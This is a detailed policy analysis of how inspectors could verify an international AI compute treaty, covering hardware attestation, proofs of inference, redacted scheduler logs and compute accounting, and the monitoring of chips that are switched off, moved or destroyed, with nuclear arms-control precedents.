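A chip with a secret key can prove its identity and also help inspectors verify what software a machine has loaded. In hardware attestation, the machine computes a hash of the software it loads, and the chip signs the hash. Inspectors then compare it with the hashes of software that both sides have approved. They could check all 100,800 chips in the invented facility remotely, and they would learn almost nothing about the code from the hashes.

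Much of the software that developers use can run both training and inference, so its hash would not show which one the chip was doing. Approved software would therefore have to be unable to train, and reviewers from both sides would have to read its code to confirm this.

Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually give verifiers the smallest margin of error of any approach. Data centers already use some of them for security, including secure boot, which stops a machine from starting with unauthorized software, and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. Cloud customers use these features mainly to protect against hackers and dishonest staff, but an inspector needs them to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory.

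Scher and Thiergart's doubts about keys in existing chips apply even more strongly here. A host that extracted one key could use another machine to sign false reports while the real chip trained a model. A country might also distrust chips designed in a rival country, since the manufacturer could have built in a weakness. Baker and colleagues suggest using open designs and scanning finished chips to check that they match. Chips that fail this standard might need replacing, which would make attestation a poor basis for the first agreement. Until then, attestation is useful mainly as an easy check that would catch a careless host.

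### Proofs that reveal almost nothing

A cryptographic proof would let the host show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. The host first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It then runs the model and computes a proof from every step of that run. An inspector can check the proof on an ordinary computer. If the mathematics is sound, the host has practically no chance of producing a valid proof for a false claim, whatever hardware it uses.

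Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which uses short proofs called zkSNARKs. Anthropic's main example is a customer who wants to know that a cheaper model hasn't secretly replaced the one they asked for. The company also thinks such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving an answer adds 70 to 95 times the computing used for the inference itself. The prototype handles mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. If the invented facility proved every answer, little more than 1% of its computing would go toward producing the answers. If inspectors picked one answer in a thousand at random for proof, the proofs would add 7–9.5% to the computing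 used for inference, which a host might accept.

Other researchers are trying to avoid full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to a record of every step in the calculation and then reveal a few randomly chosen entries. In their test on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, this was much faster than a full proof, which took minutes. But the revealed entries are pieces of the actual calculation, so a host might agree to show them only to a computer behind an information barrier.

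According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had made such proofs practical. However, its technical post described a temporary limit of about 16,000 tokens, or fragments of words.

Even a perfect proof of inference with no overhead would not rule out secret training. The host could prove that a thousand answers came from the declared model while the chips in the next hall trained another one. To rule out secret training with proofs, inspectors would have to account for all the chips' time, and proofs of a complete training run are further from practical use than proofs of inference. For now, proofs are better suited to a host that wants to show what its declared model did.

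### What visitors can do and what has to stay

During a three-day visit, inspectors could clamp probes onto some trays, ask staff to run known jobs and check a few signed reports. They would learn whether the host's description of its permitted work was plausible, but not what the chips had done the month before.

Inspectors can only get evidence from the time between visits through equipment left on site. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that current probes would probably need continuous monitoring on site. Taps have to stay in place, and recomputation needs a trustworthy record made when the job runs, even if the trusted cluster repeats the sample weeks later.

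In the invented facility, staff might fit the sealed boxes over several weeks, and inspectors might come on several separate days to record the reference. The probes would then run all year. Inspectors would return for a few days at a time to check seals, replace some probes and take the old ones away for dismantling, run test jobs to confirm that the monitor still worked, and choose records for recomputation.

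A host might accept permanent equipment if it wanted the same evidence from its rivals. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes developers and countries that would like to slow down but fear that others will race ahead. They could come to want monitoring equipment at home in exchange for having it abroad.

The equipment is not ready. David, who does not claim to be an expert, expects that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would have to switch data centers off and check on them with inspectors and satellites. Inspectors would have a simpler job during the shutdown, because a probe can show that a rack draws no power without anyone having to interpret the signal. Better instruments would let the data centers switch back on, which gives hosts a commercial reason to help develop them.

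## What could redacted job-scheduler logs show?

AI data centers already keep job-scheduler logs, so inspectors could use them before any new monitoring equipment is ready. The logs also cover the weeks between visits. But the host writes them and can change them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. Verifying allocation depends on whether inspectors can trust records like these.

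### What a scheduler records

Slurm is a free scheduler that many research and AI clusters use. SchedMD's manual page for *sacct*, the command that displays Slurm's records, lists more than 100 fields. They include each job's number, name, user and account, the resources and machines it received, and when it started and ended. Slurm also records whether the job finished, failed, or stopped because a machine broke, and an exit code showing whether the program ended normally. Other fields hold the energy used, the folder the job ran in and the full command that launched it.

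Kubernetes, which many companies use for inference services, groups programs into "pods", each of which runs on one machine. It records each pod's name, machine, requested resources and start time, and an exit code when a program stops. But by default it deletes event records after an hour, so the host would have to copy them to permanent storage.

Neither scheduler distinguishes training jobs from inference jobs. Slurm has a free-text field for describing workloads, but inspectors who relied on it would be trusting the host's description. An inference service serving millions of customers may also appear as one job that runs for months, with no record of individual requests.

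Inspectors can get an incomplete picture from an accurate log if they ask for it in the wrong way. If a job crashes and Slurm restarts it under the same number, the standard report shows only the latest attempt. Suppose a job ran on 1,008 chips for ten days, crashed, and then ran for two more. Inspectors who didn't ask for the earlier attempt would miss 241,920 chip-hours. Ordinary users normally see only their own jobs, so the inspectors should watch an administrator run an agreed search that covers all users.

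After a job has finished, staff can use standard commands to change its comment and one of its exit codes. An administrator with full control of the database could change anything else.

### Which fields to show

A host could show some fields in full, replace names with consistent code numbers, make some figures less precise, and withhold the rest.

| Field | Proposed treatment | What it protects | What inspectors lose |
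|---|---|---|---|
| Trays and number of chips | Show | Nothing | Nothing |
| Start and end times | Show on site, round to the hour in copies that leave | Exact timing of experiments | Short gaps between jobs |
| Final state and restarts | Show | Nothing | Nothing |
| User and account | Replace with a code number | Names of customers and staff | Who is behind a job |
| Job name | Replace with a code number | Project names | A clue to the job's purpose |
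| Energy and memory used | Round to the nearest 10% | Efficiency, size of the model | Small mismatches with meters |
| Command, folder and file names | Withhold | Training settings, names of datasets | The best written evidence of purpose |
| Comments | Withhold | Staff discussion | Little, since staff can edit them |

The host should assign the code numbers at random and keep the key in a safe on site. If it hashed the customers' names instead, an inspector could hash the names of a few thousand companies and look for matches.

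Each customer also needs to keep the same number over time. Suppose a host split a training run of twice the draft treaty's threshold into four jobs of 140,000 chip-hours each. If the customer's number changed with each job, inspectors would see four apparently unrelated customers instead of one customer running four similar jobs in a row.

Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study this tactic of splitting or modifying work to avoid a rule. They are fairly optimistic about detecting it, but they assume that a cloud provider is looking for the evasion. Under a treaty, the provider might be helping its customer and could give one company four code numbers. Inspectors would therefore need to check a few code numbers against the contracts behind them, perhaps by letting one inspector from a third country see the names.

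Rounding job times to the nearest hour could hide undeclared computing. If one job ended at 9:31 and the next began at 10:29, both times would round to 10:00 and the 58 minutes between them would disappear. A host that used such a gap once a day on every tray could hide about 4% of its computing. Inspectors should calculate the totals on site, using the exact times.

### What sizes and timing give away

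Google has published redacted logs from its data centers for researchers. *Yet More Google Compute Cluster Trace Data* (Wilkes, 2020) describes the first set as a record of every job submission and scheduling decision in one cluster over 29 days in May 2011. Google hashed the names of jobs and users, left the times unchanged, and divided the amounts of memory and processing by the largest value. A 2019 set also left out all information about end users and their data.

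Reiss and Hellerstein (2012) warn in *Obfuscatory obscanturism* that redacted logs can still disclose confidential information by accident, as the Netflix Prize data did. Netflix released film ratings without subscribers' names, but researchers identified some subscribers by comparing the ratings with public reviews.

An AI company could lose its anonymity in a similar way. If customer 17's inference jobs doubled in size on the day a certain company launched a product, the code number would no longer hide that company's identity. A rival could then read its job history. Hundreds of small jobs followed by one that filled a data hall for six weeks would suggest that the company had finished its experiments and started training a new model. Frequent restarts would suggest that the training was going badly. Even a coded job name, if it appeared every night, would show that the company was repeating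 the same test.

Google's rescaling hides the true size of each job, which inspectors can't accept because they need the actual number of chips to calculate chip-hours. Compute accounting depends most on job sizes and times, which also reveal the most about a company's plans.

The best solution is to keep the full log in the building. A computer that both sides have examined could process it and report only the totals and any contradictions. Inspectors would also see a few hundred randomly chosen entries, which would reveal much less about the company's plans than the full log.

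### Fixing the log before anyone asks for it

The host can commit to its log the same way it commits to its cable map, by hashing each entry together with a random number. At the end of each hour, it pairs the hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. The final hash is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the jobs, so the host can send it to the inspectors immediately. Two weeks of hourly hashes would take less than 11 kilobytes.

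Later, the inspectors choose an entry at random. The host reveals it, along with its random number and the hashes needed to recompute the path to the top of the tree. With one entry for each of the invented facility's 25,200 trays, the host would have to supply about 15 hashes.

A match shows that an entry hasn't changed, but the host might have left others out. To prevent that, the log should account for every tray at every minute, including idle time and repairs. The inspectors could then name a tray and a minute, and the host would have to produce the entry covering them. If the host had omitted or altered entries covering 1% of the trays' time, checking 300 random tray-minute pairs would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

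A more careful cheat could commit to two entries for the same tray and hour, one true and one false, and decide later which to reveal. The host should therefore sort the entries by tray and time and reveal the neighbors of each chosen entry, so that two entries for the same tray and hour would appear side by side.

None of this proves that the entries were true when the host wrote them. A host that planned a secret training run could record the chips as idle from the start, commit to those false entries, and later reveal entries that match the commitment. The hourly deadline still makes cheating harder, because the host has to write the false entries before it knows which entries inspectors will check or what other evidence they will have.

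### Making the chip-hours add up

Over 14 days, the invented facility's 100,800 chips provide 33,868,800 chip-hours (100,800 × 14 × 24). Declared jobs, idle time and repairs must add up to that total. Suppose the log gives these figures:

| Use | Share | Chip-hours | Equivalent number of chips running throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for customers | 65% | 22,014,720 | 65,520 |
| Approved training and research | 25% | 8,467,200 | 25,200 |
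| Idle | 7% | 2,370,816 | 7,056 |
| Repairs and maintenance | 2% | 677,376 | 2,016 |
| Unexplained | 1% | 338,688 | 1,008 |
| Total | 100% | 33,868,800 | 100,800 |

The unexplained 1% equals 14 racks running for the whole two weeks. If the chips ran at H100 speed, that would be enough for a training run at the draft treaty's threshold, with almost 60,000 chip-hours left over.

The missing time could have an innocent explanation, such as unsynchronized clocks or a few minutes lost whenever one job replaces another. The inspectors should check how it is distributed across the trays. If it were spread evenly, it would come to about 14 minutes per tray per day, which might well be the time between jobs. If it were concentrated on 252 trays with no entries at all, the host would need to give a much fuller explanation.

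The totals should also come from a separate timeline for each tray. Otherwise, the host could count one tray's work twice to make up for another tray that was missing from the log, and the grand total would still be right.

A host that cheated competently would record a secret run as something permitted instead of leaving a gap in the logs. The idle and repair figures are both large enough to hide one. At the fault rate in Meta's Llama 3 paper, the facility would have about 350 faults in 14 days. If each fault put a whole rack out of service for 12 hours, repairs would take up 302,400 chip-hours. The host would need maintenance records to explain the other 375,000 or so chip-hours logged as repair, which is more than the unexplained 1%.

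### A proposal to publish the totals

Dean and Larsen (2026), researchers at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, want AI companies to publish accounts like these. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes slowing AI progress by moving computing power away from capabilities research (work that makes models more capable) and toward safety research and serving customers. Outsiders would need to check that a company had done this, so the plan includes "verified compute allocation disclosures".

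Each company would keep a database of all its jobs, listing the owner or customer account, type of chip, time and GPU-hours used. For research jobs, the database would also include the code and datasets. For inference, it would record which model ran, how many tokens it processed and whether the results were later used in training. It would also include transcripts, unless the company had agreed not to retain the customer's data. Slurm records much less detail than this, and a treaty host would want to keep most of the database from inspectors.

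The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Software and staff would then classify the jobs. Anything that improved capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also helped safety. The company would estimate idle time separately, including time on spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would check them. In one example, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle. The report would also give an estimated error rate, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, which the company would choose at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 10% of the computing reported as outside capabilities research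 actually belonged to it, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project, though readers would still have to recognize it from the description.

Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) likewise says that a central problem is deciding which activities to count. The difficulty would remain under a treaty that limited individual training runs, because the parties would have to decide, for example, whether the limit covered failed attempts and the computing that another model used to generate training data.

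Dean and Larsen don't expect the basic version to withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under such pressure. In a newsletter version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published it quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail, so the 6% is best treated as a rough target.

Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error is a share of all computing, a company that had promised to spend no more than 15% of its computing on capabilities research might be spending 21%. That could still be a large reduction from 64%. At the invented facility, however, the same error would be about 2 million chip-hours every two weeks, enough for seven training runs at the draft treaty's threshold.

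A treaty would also need different penalties. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, then move them to financial reports or another channel with real liability. The risk of a lawsuit might deter an executive from lying to investors, but not if the government had ordered the lie.

### Do most limits need this accounting?

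Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI development short of switching off the chips needs such accounting. Otherwise, a company could follow the limit on the chips auditors can see and break it on others.

For example, suppose companies had to wait a few months before using a new model in their own research. Auditors would have to check that no internal job ran the model during that time and that the records included every job. A rule requiring approval before a training run would need the same checks. Lifland says he has medium confidence in the argument. He thinks making the disclosures public is desirable but less necessary than the auditing. That priority would suit a treaty whose parties want to keep the figures confidential.

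The main replies concern which limit to choose. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather block companies' internal use of new models than reallocate their computing. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026, the usernames of Lifland and Dean) finds that capping research computing is about as good as delaying internal use, or slightly better, and recommends ideally combining the two. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favors government power to block dangerous models and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve its successors. These proposals still require accounting, because a company could ignore a waiting period on hidden chips.

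*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification between hostile states, argues that totals, such as the share of computing that goes to training, provide too little information to rule out covert development. It calls for tamper-resistant evidence of each job. This is a good objection to relying on published percentages, but inspectors would still need the totals to know whether they had evidence for every job.

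### Checking the log against machines and people

Meters are most useful for checking idle time. If 7% of the invented facility is idle, the log will list an average of 1,764 trays as idle. Suppose 252 of them are really training a model. If inspectors had independent power readings for 20 of the supposedly idle trays, chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one that was training. Slurm's energy figures wouldn't be enough, because they come from the host's software and are accurate only when a job has its machines to itself.

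AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the declared jobs that use the most computing and audit whether they are capabilities research. In any two-week period at the invented facility, no more than about 1,200 jobs could each use a tenth of the computing needed for a threshold run. Inspectors could check the size and timing of all of them, then have a trusted cluster rerun parts of a few. They should also include some smaller jobs, chosen at random, or a host would split its secret run into pieces too small to attract attention.

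Staff interviews can test log entries about events that leave little physical evidence, especially repairs. Suppose the log shows 14 racks under repair for 12 days. Inspectors could interview technicians from different shifts separately, ask what was wrong and which parts they replaced, and compare their answers with the entries the host committed to at the time. A manager could easily forge a repair record, but to support it would also have to brief everyone who should have seen those racks out of service.

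Inspectors should ask employees about memorable events, such as a power failure or a crash that stopped a whole hall, because even honest employees forget things. If two accounts differ, the inspectors should examine more log entries before accusing anyone. They should also agree with the host on which topics are off limits, since an engineer explaining why a job failed could easily reveal a training method.

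Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple, with plenty of precedent, but are unsure how effective they would be against accomplices who lie well. Better lie detection might help, although they warn that governments could abuse it. The chemical treaty also allows a host representative to be in the room during interviews, and a technician is unlikely to contradict a manager in front of one. Baker and colleagues therefore also propose confidential whistleblower programs. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, and a secret run on 14 racks might involve only a handful.

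Inspectors may find that no one remembers some jobs. Dean and Larsen's database would record which AI agent started a research job, but the engineer responsible for that agent may never have looked at most of the jobs it launched. For those jobs, inspectors would have to rely on the agent's own records, which the host also controls.

An evaluator who worked alongside the staff every day would notice more than a visitor. Amodei wants frontier AI companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland (2026) supports the idea in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. An evaluator with that access might hear that a team was building the next model with jobs logged as safety research. An American company might accept an evaluator from its own government or a licensed auditor, but it would be very unlikely to accept one from China, because employee-like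 access would expose most of what managed access is supposed to protect.

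## How could inspectors verify that chips were switched off, moved or destroyed?

An agreement might require a host to switch some chips off, move them to a building that is easier to watch, or destroy them. Inspectors would want to know how quickly idle chips could start again, whether the chips that left one site are the same ones that reached another, and whether anyone could repair the shredded chips.

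### Switching chips off

The simplest claim to check is that an entire site has no power. Scher and Thiergart suggest measuring the site's power draw, finding out what backup generators it has, and perhaps using thermal imaging from outside.

A power meter is much more useful at an idle site than at a busy one. When the invented facility is running, a 0.5% error in the main meter can be as large as the power draw of seven racks. With the halls switched off, the lights, cameras and pumps might draw 500 kilowatts, and the same percentage error would be only 2.5 kilowatts, far less than the roughly 94 kilowatts that a single working rack draws. Inspectors would need a smaller meter, because one built for 131 megawatts may be inaccurate at such a low load. They would also have to seal the generators and backup batteries.

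Cutting power to the whole building also stops any ordinary servers there, which might hold a hospital's records. Scher and Thiergart suggest unplugging only the AI servers instead. Cameras or visits could confirm this, and they note that chips stacked on a table clearly can't be running.

The harder problem is how quickly the host could bring the chips back into use. Suppose, as before, that it has 50 people who can each plug in a cable every 30 seconds and five crews that can each move a rack in two hours. Suppose also that one person needs five minutes to break a seal and reconnect a rack's power. The third column gives the earliest that a training run at the draft treaty's threshold could finish, assuming that the chips run at H100 speed, scaling is perfect and each rack joins the run as soon as it is ready.

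| Method | Time to restart the whole site | Earliest end of a threshold run | When inspectors would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips switched off, cameras watching | Minutes | About 3 hours | At once if the video is live, otherwise when they collect it |
| Main power disconnected and metered | Under an hour | 3 to 4 hours | Within minutes if the meter reports live |
| Racks unplugged and sealed | Over 2 hours | About 4 hours | At once with electronic seals, otherwise on the next visit |
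| Interconnect cables unplugged | 17 hours | About 10 hours | On the next visit, or when a camera shows staff at the switches |
| Racks locked in a sealed store on site | 23 days | A little over 2 days | At once with an electronic seal on the door, otherwise on the next visit |

Live meters and electronic seals give the fastest warning. A locked store causes the longest delay, but the host could start training with the first few hundred racks before the 23 days are up. Unplugging the interconnect doesn't make the chips idle, because each rack can still work alone, so it would be useful mainly in addition to another method.

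### The freeze at Yongbyon

In 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium facilities, most of them at Yongbyon. The IAEA kept inspectors in the country continuously. According to an IAEA account, they had 15 cameras and could carry out surprise inspections within an hour.

North Korea took less than three weeks to end the freeze. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that North Korea asked the agency on December 12, 2002, to remove its seals and cameras. Between December 21 and 24, North Korea cut the seals and disabled the cameras itself. It told the inspectors that the reactor would restart within one to two months, then ordered them out of the country.

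The monitoring worked in that the IAEA knew about the first broken seals the same day, and other governments had weeks to respond before the reactor could run. If a host cut the seals on a data center, governments would have only hours to respond.

After a new agreement with North Korea, an IAEA team arrived on July 14, 2007, confirmed that five facilities had shut down, and applied seals (IAEA, 2007). The agency needed a few more weeks to install its monitoring equipment. On April 14, 2009, North Korea ended all cooperation, with even less warning than the time before. The IAEA reported that its inspectors removed their seals and switched off the cameras on April 15 and left on April 16. In those two days, the invented facility could have completed 17 training runs at the threshold.

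Monitoring a shutdown with seals and cameras is cheap. An IAEA (2007) estimate put the initial costs in North Korea at €1.7 million for 2007 and €2.2 million for 2008, including cameras, other equipment and staff. But seals and cameras cover only the places where inspectors install them. The 2002 crisis began after the United States reported that North Korea had acknowledged a secret uranium enrichment program, which monitoring the freeze at Yongbyon could not have revealed.

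A treaty that needs weeks of warning would have to make idle chips slower to restart. The 2015 Iran deal, under which Iran limited its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief, did this with one group of centrifuges at a pilot plant. It required Iran to remove the rotors, controls and electrical systems, and to inject epoxy resin into the pipes (UN Security Council, 2016). A data center host could remove the power units from its racks, but it could probably buy more. The trays of chips would be hardest to replace, so a long shutdown would work best if the host moved the chips elsewhere.

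### Centrifuges in Hall B

Iran did something similar with its surplus centrifuges. It kept 5,060 of its oldest model, the IR-1, installed at its Natanz plant and put the rest in Hall B there. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* puts the surplus from Natanz at about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 more advanced machines. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* cites an analysis that found Iran was removing about 147 IR-1s a day. In January 2016, the IAEA (2016) confirmed that the surplus from Natanz was in storage under continuous monitoring.

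Iran had another year to remove surplus centrifuges from its second plant, at Fordow. Amano (2017) confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran Concerning Centrifuge Removal* that Iran met the deadline.

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran take centrifuges out of storage only to replace broken ones of the same type, one for one, and the IAEA had to confirm each failure before Iran removed the broken centrifuge. Inspectors could visit every day if they asked, and they could use electronic seals that transmitted their status. These rules would suit a store of idle chips. The replacement rule is especially useful because a host could otherwise restart a data hall gradually by claiming to make repairs.

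But storage leaves the machines intact. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped complying in stages from 2019. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed by June 2025. Iran had removed all of the IAEA's equipment for monitoring the deal in June 2022, so the agency permanently lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge" about how many centrifuges Iran had made and owned.

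Crisis Group describes how, as the Iran nuclear deal broke down, Iran moved equipment for making centrifuge parts from a workshop at Karaj to Natanz. Inspectors found the machines under seal at Natanz and could conclude that they weren't running. But Iran withheld the memory cards from the IAEA's cameras, so the agency couldn't tell whether Iran had started making parts at another site, in Esfahan. A data center camera should therefore send a signal out of the country continuously. The host might object to live video of a working hall, but video of an idle one would reveal little, and a report of "no movement" would be enough.

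Chip inspectors could recover from a gap more easily if the host buys its chips abroad, because they could compare a new count with the manufacturer's records. Iran made its own centrifuges, so no outside seller had a list, and a country that makes its own chips would present the same difficulty. The dispute over Iran's inventory is still open. According to the IAEA (2026), its board asked for reports on the number of centrifuges in November 2025, and on the same day Iran told the agency that an agreement they had reached in Cairo was "no longer valid".

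### Moving one rack

Suppose the host wants to move one rack of 72 chips from the invented facility to another declared site. The host's 14-day notice under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues should list the rack, its 18 trays, all 72 serial numbers, the destination and the route.

On the day of the move, inspectors check each chip's secret-key signature while the rack still has power. Staff then shut the rack down and take out the drives, which can stay behind because they do no computing. The inspectors check that all 18 trays are still in place and seal the rack inside a crate. They photograph the seal and send the picture ahead.

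An inspector could follow the truck, or the crate could carry an electronic seal and a location tracker. The tracker alone would be weak evidence, since Scher and Thiergart warn that GPS signals are easy to fake. On arrival, a second team compares the seal with the photograph, counts the trays and repeats the signature test. The register for the invented facility drops from 100,800 chips to 100,728, and the other site's rises by 72. The treaty body should make both changes on the same day, because waiting for the regular 90-day update could leave the rack on the wrong list for almost three months.

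The signature test would reveal if someone swapped a tray in transit, while the seal is meant to show that nobody used the chips. One rack would need more than five months to reach the treaty's training threshold, so a late truck carrying a single rack is of little concern. But a convoy of 140 racks could reach it in 28 hours if the drivers stopped at a secret building with enough power. Large shipments therefore need a strict arrival time and an escort.

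The draft lets a host move chips in an emergency and report the move afterwards. This would be hard to refuse when, for example, a data hall is flooding. Inspectors should then check both the original location and the new one within hours, and ask to see evidence of the emergency.

### Counting the same chips twice

A host with two declared sites could use one set of chips to pass both inspections. Suppose it has secretly moved 14 racks from the second site to an undeclared building. Inspectors count the racks at the first site on Monday and find none missing. That night, five crews take about six hours to disconnect 14 of that site's racks and load them onto trucks. By Wednesday, those racks fill the gaps at the second site, in time for Thursday's count.

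Inspectors could count two sites at once to prevent chips from being moved between them and counted twice. This would take twice as many people as counting one site at a time, and neither site could move any chips until both teams had finished. Counting 20 sites at once would be a huge operation.

Unique identities are cheaper, but their usefulness depends on how inspectors check them. Suppose inspectors opened 270 of 1,400 racks at each site. If they looked for a chip that appeared in both samples, they would have only about a 41% chance of catching the host, because they would have to pick the same borrowed rack at both sites. If they instead compared each chip with the list for the site where they found it, the chance would be 95%, because they would only have to open a borrowed rack at the second site.

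As with a count at a single site, this works only if the host submits its lists before it knows the dates, and if inspectors check the secret keys, not just the labels.

### Bringing scattered chips together

The draft treaty would cause many such moves, because its consolidation article gives each state 120 days to find every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit and put it in a declared facility. Foreign inspectors could accompany the local authorities, ask for records showing who held each shipment, and make surprise visits. If a state spread its chips over too many sites to monitor, the treaty body could order it to use fewer.

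Large data centers would stay where they are, under their current owners. A company with a few hundred chips would have to send them to a monitored building and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues consider this a modest burden, because many companies already rent chips that way. They suggest that governments also buy small clusters or subsidize electricity for owners who cooperate.

An appendix gives a more gradual timetable. Monitoring would start on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 at those above 1,000 and by day 100 at those above 100. The smallest clusters covered by the treaty could take two years, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text. The longer period looks more realistic, but it would give a state more time to hide chips.

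The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. That would be fast enough to count chips at a site with guarded doors, but far too slow to check that chips were still off, since the invented facility could finish four threshold runs in that time. Sites with idle chips would need resident inspectors or live instruments.

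The draft would require a state leaving the treaty to give a year's notice and, during that year, to hand over its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. North Korea's behavior in 2002 and 2009 suggests that a government determined to leave might not wait. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave these out of the treaty text.

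### Destroying a chip for good

The draft would ban a state from destroying AI chips without oversight and require a certificate for each destruction. It leaves the methods to an annex that nobody has written.

The GPU package itself has to be destroyed, because a repair shop could take the GPUs off a smashed server's board and mount them on a new one. In a GB300 rack, each package contains two processor dies and eight stacks of memory, so drilling a hole through one die might leave usable parts. The draft also bans selling or salvaging components without permission.

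The first START treaty had a useful rule about where to cut. To eliminate a heavy bomber, a country had to sever the tail and fuselage at places that were obviously not assembly joints, so that mechanics couldn't bolt the aircraft back together. The United States did this to B-52s in Arizona with a guillotine. The pieces then had to lie in the open for 90 days so that Russian satellites could photograph them.

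New START also let the parties convert some weapons instead of cutting them up, and this caused a dispute. In 2018, Russia said it couldn't confirm that the United States had made 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers unable to carry out nuclear missions. A host would invite the same dispute if it disabled chips with software or by burning out a fuse, and would reduce that risk by breaking them instead.

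Inspectors have to confirm a chip's identity before anyone destroys it, because fragments could have come from anything. A working chip can pass the signature test, but one that no longer works may fail it, so a host could hand over cheap fakes as dead chips and keep the real ones. Inspectors could X-ray every chip presented as broken and send a random few to a neutral laboratory, which would compare them with genuine ones.

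The chips should then go straight to be destroyed, in view of both teams and at least two cameras. Snapping each package in a press and photographing the pieces beside the serial number before shredding them would be better than shredding the chips whole, which would destroy the evidence too. The inspectors should look inside the press and the shredder before and after each batch. At one chip a minute, destroying the 1,008 chips from 14 racks would take about 17 hours. Destroying all the chips in the facility would take 70 days, working day and night.

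The treaty body should also cancel the identity of each destroyed chip. If the chip's key later signed a message, inspectors would know that someone had copied the key or faked the destruction.

### What the host may wipe beforehand

The host has little reason to give anyone access to its stored data. GPU memory loses its contents without power, so the main risk is the drives, of which 14 racks can hold up to 2,268. Staff can remove the drives and erase or shred them before the inspectors take custody of the trays. Staff should also erase the small memory chips that hold each board's settings, but if the signature test depends on those chips, they should wait until after the test.

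Erasing everything immediately could also destroy evidence. If inspectors have an open question about what those racks did last month, the host should lock the drives in a safe that neither side can open alone, and wipe them once the question is settled.

Companies already hire disposal firms that issue certificates for the equipment they destroy. A good certificate lists each serial number, the method, the date and the person responsible. But customers usually have to take the firm's word for it, and some hire unqualified firms. In 2022, Morgan Stanley agreed to pay a $35 million penalty after hiring a moving company with no experience in data destruction to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. Some turned up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. A treaty certificate should be signed by inspectors who watched the destruction, and include the results of the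 identity tests and the photographs.

### The price of an easy check

Inspectors could verify a full shutdown with existing equipment, but the shutdown would be expensive. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips in the invented facility would be worth about $3.2 billion. If they have a useful life of four years, a one-year shutdown would waste almost $800 million of hardware, not counting the effect on customers who lost a service.

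Scher and colleagues therefore prefer to keep most chips running under supervision, though they concede that this leaves the world less time to react if a state breaks out of the treaty. If every state had destroyed its chips and closed the factories that make them, a government that wanted to start again might need a decade or more. Scher and colleagues don't think the extra time is clearly worth what the world would lose.

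Their argument is stronger against destruction than against a short shutdown. Switching a site off for a month while inspectors install meters and record permitted work would cost a small fraction of the hardware's value, and the host could reverse it. Under a ban meant to last years, a host that shuts its chips down loses almost as much as if it had none, but other governments get only a few hours' warning if it restarts them.

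### Trying it on retired chips

Most of these procedures would be easy to rehearse on old hardware. A company that is replacing a few racks could lend the old ones after wiping the drives, so nobody would need to worry about a model leaking. Older chips may lack a secret key that inspectors can use, so the organizers should include some recent chips that have failed or come from a canceled order.

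The organizers could begin by timing a restart from each idle state, since the hours in the table above are assumptions. A crew might reconnect a sealed rack in two minutes, or need a day to find out why a cooling pump won't start. The organizers could also record when each alarm reached the inspectors' office and whether anyone there noticed it, including at night.

A truck journey would test the seals and paperwork. The control team could replace one tray with a dummy on the way, or send the same rack to two sites a day apart, and see whether inspectors could detect the deception from the registers.

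Retired chips would be most useful for testing destruction, because nobody can practice it on chips that are still in commercial use. The organizers could break 24 chips by each of three methods, then give the pieces to a skilled repair shop with a month and a generous budget. If the shop revived even one, the treaty shouldn't accept that method. If it revived none, the true survival rate could still be as high as 12%, and the organizers would have to break about 300 chips, with none revived, to lower that limit to 1%. A separate team could try to recover data from the drives that the host had erased, so that hosts would know whether they could safely release the trays.

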